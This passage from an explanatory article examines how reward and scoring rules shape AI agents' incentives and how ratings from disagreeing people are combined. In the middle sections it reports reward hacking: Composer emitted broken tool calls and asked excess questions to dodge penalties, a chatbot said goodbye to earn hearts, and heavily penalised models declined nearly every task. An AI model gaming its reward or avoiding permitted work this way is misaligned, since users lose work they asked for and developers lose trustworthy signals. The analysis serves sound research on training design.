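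A more important limit for an agent with many raters is that the feedback was always correct, because it came from the benchmark's automatic checker. The researchers didn't study noisy feedback, which may matter more for notes than for weights. A mistaken penalty in a policy-gradient update shifts a probability slightly, and other people's ratings can outweigh it, but a mistaken note can completely change what the agent does in the next similar case. If the memory is shared, this can happen for every user. However, people can read and delete a note, which they can't do with a change to the weights. The memory system in the study includes filters against malicious and low-value notes and a trust score for each lesson, but the experiment didn't test how well these work when raters are wrong or disagree.

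The use of notes is also limited by how much text a model can take in at once. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by using notes to train the model's weights, without a numerical reward. The model first plays a game and writes down what it has learned from the game's text messages, such as a message that a move was illegal. A frozen copy of the model then reads these notes and acts as a teacher. The model itself writes responses without the notes, and training adjusts its weights until the probability it gives to each next token matches the teacher's. The improved model then plays again and writes better notes, which are used for the next round of training.

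In tests of the method, small language models played two puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. As the notes grew, success rose and then levelled off. Training the notes into the weights raised performance above that level, and each further round raised it again. In one of the games, the model's responses also shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round. The method resembles the training on users' complaints in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, which also compares a model's output with and without extra text in its context. But a game always responds to the same illegal move in the same way, whereas users of a shared agent may leave notes that contradict each other. To train those notes into the weights, somebody would have to decide which of them the teacher should read.

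## How the scoring rule sets the agent's incentives

Training pushes an agent towards behaviour that scores higher, so what it learns depends on how the developer turns people's responses into scores. The developer decides which responses to count, which cases to exclude and how large penalties should be relative to rewards. Poor choices can teach an agent to avoid hard work or end conversations early, even if every rater is sincere.

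### The avoidance calculation

Suppose a coding agent scores +1 when it completes a task and −1 when it fails, and the developer discards cases in which the software malfunctioned. A discarded case counts as 0. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, its average score for trying is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

Trying a task has a positive average score only when the chance of success, *p*, is above 50%. At 30%, the average is −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for a discarded case. If the agent can get a case discarded, training will therefore favour doing so on any task with a chance of success below 50%.

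If failure costs 3 instead of 1, the average score for trying is *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, and the agent gains by avoiding every task on which its chance is below 75%. In general, if failure costs λ and an avoided task scores *d*, trying is better only when

*p* > (λ + *d*) / (1 + λ).

A developer who raises λ to make the agent more careful also gives it an incentive to avoid more tasks. Lowering *d* has the opposite effect. With λ = 1 and *d* = −0.5, the threshold drops to 25%, and it drops to zero when avoidance scores as low as failure.

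The agent can learn to avoid tasks without ever being rewarded for it. In the two-action example from the previous section, suppose A is a real attempt that succeeds 30% of the time and B gets the case discarded. If both actions start at 50%, an average attempt changes A's score by 0.5 × (−0.4) × 0.5 = −0.1 and B's by +0.1. The probability of B rises to about 55% because the penalties for A make A less likely, and the two probabilities must sum to 1.

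Getting no response can have the same effect as discarding a case. If people complain about wrong answers but don't respond to vague ones, and the developer scores no response as 0, a vague answer becomes the safe choice whenever the agent is likely to be wrong.

Developers sometimes want an agent to avoid answering when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The penalty λ is then 0, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. To make an agent answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the developer can set λ to *t* / (1 − *t*), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

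### Do models follow the arithmetic?

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small language model with different penalties for wrong answers. A correct answer scored +1 and "I don't know" scored 0. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the copy trained with no penalty almost always answered, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined to answer about a third of the time. The last two columns below show both copies' scores under two different rules.

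| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average score if an error costs 1 | Average score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The cautious copy gave about three fewer correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms the people who use the answers, and the ranking of the two copies reverses between the last two columns.

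Very large penalties can stop an agent from trying at all. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every question. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles at one point early in training, but this later fell to 10%, presumably because it still attempted a few and succeeded. An agent that never tries gets no evidence that it could now succeed, so it can keep declining tasks it has become able to do.

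The incentive has to be part of the training. When Mohamadi and colleagues merely told eleven leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, the models still almost never declined to answer.

Even a penalty used in training can have less effect than its size suggests. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can erase the size of the penalty. Take a group with two wrong answers and two refusals, where a refusal scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted scores are −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the refusals.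 If a wrong answer scores −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted scores are the same. The adjusted scores partly reflect the size of the penalty only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

This explains why an earlier attempt to train one model to follow different confidence targets had failed. He and colleagues removed the division, and their model then responded to a target written into the question. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. The calculation assumes that an agent's estimate of its chance of success is accurate, and this model's estimates seem to have been too high.

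### What counts as success

Cursor uses the avoidance calculation on purpose in Tab, its edit-prediction model. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so Tab should stay quiet unless the user is reasonably likely to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the scoring rule. An accepted suggestion scores +0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion scores

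0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

on average, so Tab gains by making one only when *p* is above 25%. A rejection costs a third as much as an acceptance earns, and putting λ = 1/3 into the general formula gives the same threshold.

Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose 28%. These changes roughly cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so if Tab had the same number of opportunities, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, which is a good result for a scoring rule based only on whether someone pressed a key.

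A rule that gives every acceptance the same value favours small, safe suggestions. Under the simplified Tab rule, a one-word completion with a 90% chance of acceptance scores 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance scores 0.25, even though the function could save the user much more work. Cursor's actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. The company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then began to also count the characters that users accept and keep.

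Rewarding longer output can encourage padding. In an early round of reinforcement learning, Copilot learned to produce overlong completions with too many comments, the notes programmers write to explain code. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. It now checks several measures before releasing a model, so a gain on one is less likely to hide a loss on another.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor trains Composer in short, five-hour cycles to keep the ratings current. The policy-gradient calculation assumes that the current policy produced the behaviour people rated, so every update makes the existing ratings slightly out of date. Frequent releases let Cursor collect new ones. Each update still needs a large batch of ratings because individual reactions are very noisy. Composer also learned to avoid difficult work in two ways that its developers hadn't intended.

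Jackson and colleagues report that live training improved Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. A measure of how often the agent's edits stay in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. If the first measure is a share of the edits made, an agent could also raise it by attempting only safe edits.

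#### Broken tool calls

Composer often has to call tools, which means instructing other software to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, presumably because a malformed instruction can look like a technical fault with little bearing on the quality of the agent's code. But Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these kept the failures out of its training data. Cursor was also discarding users' reactions to these failures, so their annoyance had no effect on training.

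The company fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. This lowers *d* in the avoidance formula from zero to a negative number, so a broken call no longer lets the agent avoid a penalty.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tests the same choice in a controlled comparison. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a limit on answer length, and at first about 40% of answers exceeded it. Scoring these as failures seemed unfair, because some would have been right if finished, so the researchers tried leaving them out of both the update and the group average. Accuracy on the finished answers improved, but the share of unfinished answers rose steadily and overall accuracy in training fell.

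Each finished answer was scored against the average of the other finished answers to the same question, while an unfinished one got an adjusted score of zero. The threshold was therefore that average rather than a fixed 50%, and a line of reasoning with a below-average chance of success did better if it ran out of space. The researchers called this a form of reward hacking and went back to scoring unfinished answers as failures. Under that unfair rule, the model learned to write shorter answers, and its accuracy didn't drop when they later raised the length limit.

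#### Clarifying questions

The second problem with Composer was harder to fix. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Jackson and colleagues do want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under their rule "the incentive never reverses", so Composer could always gain by asking more questions. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but they don't explain what they changed.

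Cursor couldn't simply treat every question as a failure, as it did with broken calls, because some questions are useful. One possible solution is to charge a small cost for asking and then score the agent on how the whole task turns out, though this means waiting longer for the feedback. Suppose success scores +1, failure −1 and a question costs 0.1:

- **An ambiguous request.** The agent has a 40% chance of success if it edits at once and a 90% chance if it asks first. Editing scores −0.2 on average and asking scores 0.7, so it should ask.
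- **A clear but difficult request.** The chance is 45% either way, because the user has nothing to add. Editing scores −0.1 and asking scores −0.2, so it should get on with the work.

A rule that scores every question as 0 favours asking in both cases.

#### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives an agent more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores data. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users object when their work doesn't get done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Users' objections to an attempted hack can thus alert the company to a flaw it needs to fix.

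This argument has some merit, because real users may complain about faults that the designers of a simulated user didn't think to test for. But it assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", and both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward didn't. Real users make cheating easier to catch only when they dislike the result and somebody records their dislike. Users' objections to the broken calls never reached the training process, and Cursor's monitoring revealed the excess of questions. People also don't object to tricks they enjoy, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

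### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn more hearts from users. People using the Meta AI assistant could press and hold one of its messages to add a heart emoji, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to train on and related to lasting satisfaction. Hearts had the strongest link with whether new users stayed. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

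People who already like the chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to come back, so this link doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the examples, far above the natural rate. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user had disliked it, been satisfied with it or never thought of reacting. TAMER, by contrast, makes no update when a trainer gives no feedback.

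The reward model predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

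#### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, which were scored by separate reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
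|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.1% | 0.1097% (up 9.7%) | 0.128% (up 28%) |
| Helpfulness score | – | down 4% | down 16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's introduction says the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

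The gains were about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 7 to 187, so the true gain could be close to zero. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many. The evidence for the larger gain is much stronger.

The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often use a heart to end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The pleasant conversation probably caused both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two go together. The chatbot could therefore raise its score by saying goodbye, which is much easier than making a conversation pleasant. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply says that it was nice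 chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

This result is odd because the signal was chosen partly for its ability to predict that users would stay. Han and colleagues suggest trying retention itself as a signal in future work, but warn that such long-term outcomes are harder to model.

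#### Whose satisfaction do the hearts record?

Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. After training, they increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A user who gets a correct spreadsheet formula may be just as satisfied, but is much less likely to press and hold to choose a heart.

Some invented numbers show how far this can distort the total. Suppose companionship makes up 10% of messages and 0.55% of those messages receive a heart, while the rate for everything else is 0.05%. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as in Meta's data, but companionship receives 55% of the hearts. If a new version raised the heart rate for companionship by 60% and lowered it by 10% for everything else, total hearts would still rise by about 28%. A company that looked only at the total would release the new version, even though it was less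 popular for 90% of messages.

With so few reactions, a handful of enthusiasts could also have a large influence, as User M did with Cobot. Cobot had a separate policy for each user, but Meta's reward model learned a single pattern from the messages that drew hearts. In effect, the chatbot learned to talk to everyone, including people who had never sent a heart, in the way its most affectionate users liked.

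### Weighting user signals against other objectives

The usual way to limit a flawed signal is to combine it with others. For a single answer, a weighted sum like Meta's gives

total = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × hearts,

where *w* is the weight on the predicted chance of a heart. Suppose two answers are equally safe, and each reward model scores them from 0 to 1. A useful answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a gushing one scores 0.6 and 0.7. Leaving out safety, the useful answer wins by 0.58 to 0.49 when *w* is 0.1. When *w* is 0.3, the gushing answer wins by 0.63 to 0.62. A modest change in one setting can reverse which behaviour training favours, without any user having changed their mind.

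In practice, Meta trained for each objective on a different set of prompts, so the chatbot wasn't trading helpfulness for hearts within a single answer. But all three objectives changed the same model parameters, so habits learned from one set of prompts could carry over to the others. Han and colleagues say they controlled the excess mainly by trying different objective weights, and they preferred the version with a weight of 0.1. This was sensible, but "bye" was already nearly three times as common in that version as in the baseline.

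They suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint, so that training rewards hearts only when helpfulness is already high. In the example above, a minimum helpfulness of 0.7 would rule out the gushing answer whatever the value of *w*. A goodbye could still earn a heart when the user was leaving. This looks like the better design when one signal is much easier to game than another, because no number of hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. However, the constraint depends on the quality of the helpfulness model, which learned from paid annotators. Users' reactions would then affect only the choice among answers that met the annotators' standard.

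### An advertising agent rated by its audience

Heart reactions come from the people the chatbot is talking to, but Meta's advertising model, AdLlama, suggests ad text to advertisers and was trained on clicks from the people who see their ads. An advertiser writes some text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which ones to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes each ad as having been "rated" by thousands of Facebook users, who either clicked on it or didn't.

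The researchers built the reward model from past campaigns in which an advertiser had tried several texts while keeping everything else the same, including the picture and the intended audience. The text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) counted as preferred. They then trained AdLlama to write text that this reward model scored highly, and penalized length because AdLlama otherwise tended to write too much.

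In a ten-week trial from February to April 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly given either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected examples. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain was probably real, but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, although they didn't create more ads.

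The extra variations suggest that advertisers liked what AdLlama wrote, but their choices didn't affect its reward. Most of them ultimately want sales, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. A teasing line that attracts curious people who never buy raises the reward without helping the advertiser. The reward also doesn't depend on whether AdLlama followed an advertiser's instructions about tone. Advertisers have some protection because no text runs until they select it, but they usually can't tell whether a line will bring in customers or only clicks.

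Facebook users have less protection. A click shows that the text caught someone's attention, and the reward is the same if they regret it a few seconds later. Users also can't reject a style of advertising by ignoring it, because the reward model only compares texts with each other, so one always ranks highest.

The trial provides little evidence about how such an agent would behave after many rounds of feedback, because Meta trained AdLlama once, on old data, and didn't update it with the results of its own ads. Composer began avoiding risky edits while it was still learning from its latest behaviour, so AdLlama had much less opportunity to learn a similar trick.

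## Combining ratings from people who disagree

When raters have conflicting goals, the rule for combining their ratings can determine which behaviour the agent learns. A developer can easily adopt such a rule without meaning to, because the standard way of training a reward model already includes one.

### One disagreement, several winners

Suppose that 100 people ask an assistant to repair the same spreadsheet formula. Sixty of them want to get on with their work and forty want to learn how such formulas work. On a scale from 0 to 1, they value three possible answers like this:

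| Answer | Value to each of the sixty | Value to each of the forty |
|---|---|---|
| A: the corrected formula alone | 1.0 | 0 |
| B: a full lesson on formulas | 0 | 1.0 |
| C: the formula with a short explanation | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Even when all raters are sincere and know what they want, the winning answer depends on how the developer combines their ratings. One well-known method is the Borda count, in which each rater ranks the answers and gives each one a point for every answer ranked below it.

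| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | C |
| Thumbs-up for anything above 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 100 | C |
| Thumbs-up only for answers above 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |

C comes second in everyone's ranking, so under the Borda count it gets one point from each person, for a total of 100. It would still get 100 points if everyone valued it at only 0.1, because a ranking doesn't record how close second place is to first.

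The two thumbs rules differ only in how strict the raters are. Developers don't usually set the threshold for a thumbs up, so a strict group of users could train a different agent from a lenient group with the same preferences.

Averaging uses the most information, but it assumes that a rating of 0.8 means the same thing to everyone. Shelton avoided comparing rewards between Cobot's users because the same number might mean different things to different people. Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate their ratings.

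### When one group rates more often

The table applies when everyone rates equally often. If the forty learners rate three times as often as the others, the developer receives 120 sets of ratings from them and 60 from the rest. The Borda scores become 120 for A, 240 for B and 180 for C. B now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed and the learners are still a minority. The strict thumbs rule also switches from A to B.

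Under the Borda count, B wins once the forty rate more than one and a half times as often as the sixty. Averaging is more robust here, because C stays ahead until the forty rate more than six times as often. If people give thumbs up leniently, C wins however often each group rates.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the same effect in the training of reward models. If group *u* supplies a share η*ᵤ* of the feedback, the pooled data shows

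P(A preferred to B) = Σ*ᵤ* η*ᵤ* · P*ᵤ*(A preferred to B),

where P*ᵤ* is the probability within that group. In the example, A beats B in 60% of comparisons when turnout is equal and in 33% when the forty rate three times as often. The reward model has no way to tell an active minority from a majority.

Users' activity often differs by much more than a factor of one and a half. For example, one of Cobot's 254 users gave almost a fifth of its feedback. Hiring annotators doesn't remove the problem. Rawat points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors doesn't capture society's preferences.

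If the developer can link ratings to accounts, it can give each person the same total weight, so that people who rate often don't count for more than people who rate rarely. This doesn't help people who never rate anything. To represent them, the developer has to know which group they belong to and assume that they want the same things as the group's active members.

### Why a reward model follows the Borda count

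Reward models trained on comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts a rater's choice from the difference between two answers' scores. It gives each answer a single score, so it treats all raters as if they had the same tastes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters' tastes differ, the fitted scores rank the answers as the Borda count would, by the share of comparisons each answer wins against randomly chosen competitors.

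A proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), has three steps:

1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
2. If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it really had, raising that answer's score improves the fit. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual share.
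3. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted share of wins, so the answers with more actual wins must have the higher scores.

In the spreadsheet example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 40%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. From these, the model predicts that A beats C 57% of the time and beats B 63% of the time. Both true figures are 60%, so each prediction is off by about three percentage points, though their average is correct.

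Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest lead into near-total dominance. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the policy for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The best policy under this trade-off gives answer *y* a probability proportional to

π_ref(*y*) · e^(*k* · *r*(*y*)),

where a larger *k* means a weaker penalty. If the three answers start out equally likely and *k* is 1, the agent ends up giving answer A 43% of the time. If *k* is 10, it gives A 93% of the time. The raters were split 60 to 40, but the forty would hardly ever see an answer they liked.

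The match with the Borda count is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that a simple reward model of this kind, which scores answers by a weighted sum of their features, can rank answer A below answer B even when every rater prefers A, which no standard voting rule would do.

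#### The choice of competitors

An answer's Borda score also depends on which other answers raters compare it with. Suppose the developer adds two clumsier paraphrases of the full lesson, B, and everyone ranks them just below it. The sixty now rank A, C, B and then the paraphrases, while the forty rank B, the paraphrases, C and then A. The Borda scores become 240 for A, 220 for C and 280 for B. B now wins because all one hundred raters rank it above the paraphrases, while only the sixty rank A and C above them.

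Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but somebody still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, measured this sensitivity with 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups valued each possible reply, then varied how often each reply would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top choice could change for 136. These figures may not carry over to chatbot answers, because they come from survey replies and the values were estimated with a statistical model. But they show that the problem isn't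 limited to invented examples.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. If everyone in the spreadsheet example valued C at 0.1 instead of 0.8, their rankings wouldn't change, so their comparisons wouldn't either. But the answer with the highest average value would change from C to A. Any method that uses only these comparisons has to treat the two cases alike, so it must get one of them wrong.

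Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and each loses 0.05 units of welfare by seeing the information, while each of the other 20% gains 1 unit. Including the information raises average welfare by 0.16, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons with responses that leave it out.

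A model trained to predict numerical ratings would learn the average value of each answer, so it would favour mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits the influence of very strong preferences, which is bad for low-income students but useful against a few fanatics.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that comparisons put answers in the right order if the disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The order can be wrong when the disagreement is systematic, with some answers dividing people and others not. The paper's method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. This can alert a developer to a divisive answer, but the developer still has to decide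 what to do about it.

#### Inconsistent raters reveal more

Real raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, especially when the difference is small. Oddly, this can help. Suppose each person compares answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, so that someone who values two answers at *x* and *y* picks the one worth *x* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* − *y*))),

where β measures how reliable their choices are. When β is 5, each of the sixty picks A over C only 73% of the time, because they nearly like C as much. The forty pick C over A 98% of the time. C therefore wins 55% of its comparisons with A, and it also wins the Borda count. A wins the Borda count only if each of the sixty picks it over C at least 87% of the time.

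Choices still don't fully reveal how strong a preference is. At the same β, a difference in value of 0.2 raises the chance of picking the better answer to 23 percentage points above 50%. A difference of 1 is five times as large but raises the chance to only 49 points above 50%, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this lost information can cost. They define a method's distortion as

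best achievable average value / average value the method achieves,

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half of what was possible.

They proved that when each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Fitting an ordinary reward model and then training with it, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, gives a distortion of at most the square of this.

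| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for an ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent, because consistent choices contain less information about strength.

A population with β = 5 shows where the minimum comes from. About 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. On average, the special answer is worth 0.20 and each of the others 0.08. But the majority's weak preference against the special answer almost exactly balances the minority's strong preference for it, so every answer wins about half its comparisons. With enough answers to choose from, any method will almost always pick one worth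 0.08 and so lose a factor of 2.5.

These results assume that every rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β and that values lie between 0 and 1. They also assume one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons from people drawn at random from the population. A deployed agent rated mostly by its keenest users doesn't meet the random sampling condition, so its losses could be larger than the formula allows. These are worst cases, though, and most populations should do better. In the spreadsheet example, choosing A loses only a factor of 1.33.

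With an ordinary reward model, the penalty for moving away from the reference model can greatly increase distortion. Suppose raters mostly compare answers X and Y with a third answer, Z, that the reference model almost never gives. The penalty keeps Z rare, so training can only favor X or Y, which raters seldom compared directly. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which Y scores higher than X because a tiny minority likes Y very much, although X is far better on average. In such cases, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

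The example requires a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be without this mismatch. An agent that learns from ratings of its own recent answers should have a smaller mismatch than one trained on an old dataset, which is a reason for frequent updates.

### Learning about raters whose type is hidden

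Shirali and colleagues asked what a developer needs to know to recover the average value of each answer. In their model, people belong to several types with different preferences, and the developer can't see which type gave a rating. They proved that anonymous comparisons can't guarantee the right ranking, even if there are infinitely many.

Asking each person to make the same comparison twice helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons. Perhaps everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 60% of the time, or 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. In the first case, about 36% of people will pick A both times (0.6 × 0.6). In the second, 60% will.

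Shirali and colleagues use paired ratings to estimate how much preferences vary, then correct the training method for this variation. The correction is only approximate, but many deployed agents already have the data for it because their users log in. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the full mix of types if preferences have a simple enough structure. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

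If every type's choice in every comparison is known, keeping only the unanimous cases gives the average preference exactly, but wastes the rest of the data. Suppose one type prefers A to B with odds of 3 to 1, and an equally common type prefers B with odds of 2 to 1. Both choose A in a quarter of cases (3/4 × 1/3) and both choose B in a sixth (1/4 × 2/3), so the odds among unanimous cases are 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. This is the product of the two types' odds for A, 3 and 1/2. In a Bradley–Terry model, multiplying odds is the same as adding differences in score, so the unanimous cases give the sum of the two types' score differences, and halving it gives the average.

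This method discards the 58% of cases in which the two types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such comparisons and reliably finds the policy that is best on average must discard every disagreement. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, a reward model trained on anonymous comparisons agreed with the true average 89.6% of the time, while one trained on unanimous labels agreed 93.9% of the time. But the researchers got the unanimous labels by resampling the types' choices until they all matched, which would be expensive with real people.

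The waste disappears if the developer trains a separate reward model for each type, averages their scores and uses the averages to train one policy. This takes more computing and memory, and the developer has to know who belongs to which type.

### Protecting the worst-off group

For developers who want something other than the highest average, Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the agent to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the agent on the lowest of the groups' rewards. In the spreadsheet example, the worst-off group gets 0 from A, 0 from B and 0.8 from C, so the method picks C. Turnout doesn't affect this result as long as the method finds both groups.

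A model trained on a single reward pooled from all raters can neglect what a minority of them want. In an experiment with the small language model GPT-2, most simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored conciseness, even though a review can be both positive and concise.

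The rule can make almost everyone worse off to benefit a tiny group. Suppose 99 people value answer X at 1 and Y at 0.5, while one person values X at 0.4 and Y at 0.5. If that person counts as a group, the rule picks Y, which raises the lowest value from 0.4 to 0.5 but cuts the average from 0.994 to 0.5. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the developer divides people into groups.

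Comparisons also don't show which group is worst off. Adding 1 to all of one group's scores leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the new scores fit the comparisons equally well. If the developer does this for the forty in the spreadsheet example, the lowest scores become 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.8 for C, and the rule switches from C to A. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. To protect the worst-off group, the developer therefore has to decide what counts as equally good for different groups, which can't be determined from comparisons.

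*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible version that maximises average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may be harmed. Protecting the worst-off is a special case. In the example of X and Y, a minimum of 0.3 for everyone would allow X, while a minimum of 0.45 would require the agent to give Y at least some of the time. The method assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Somebody still has to choose the limits, though they are easier to explain to users than a rule that always favours whoever is worst off.

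### Following the majority

The developer could also choose the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet winner. In the spreadsheet example this is A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40. A remains the Condorcet winner after the developer adds the paraphrases of B, whereas the Borda count switches to B.

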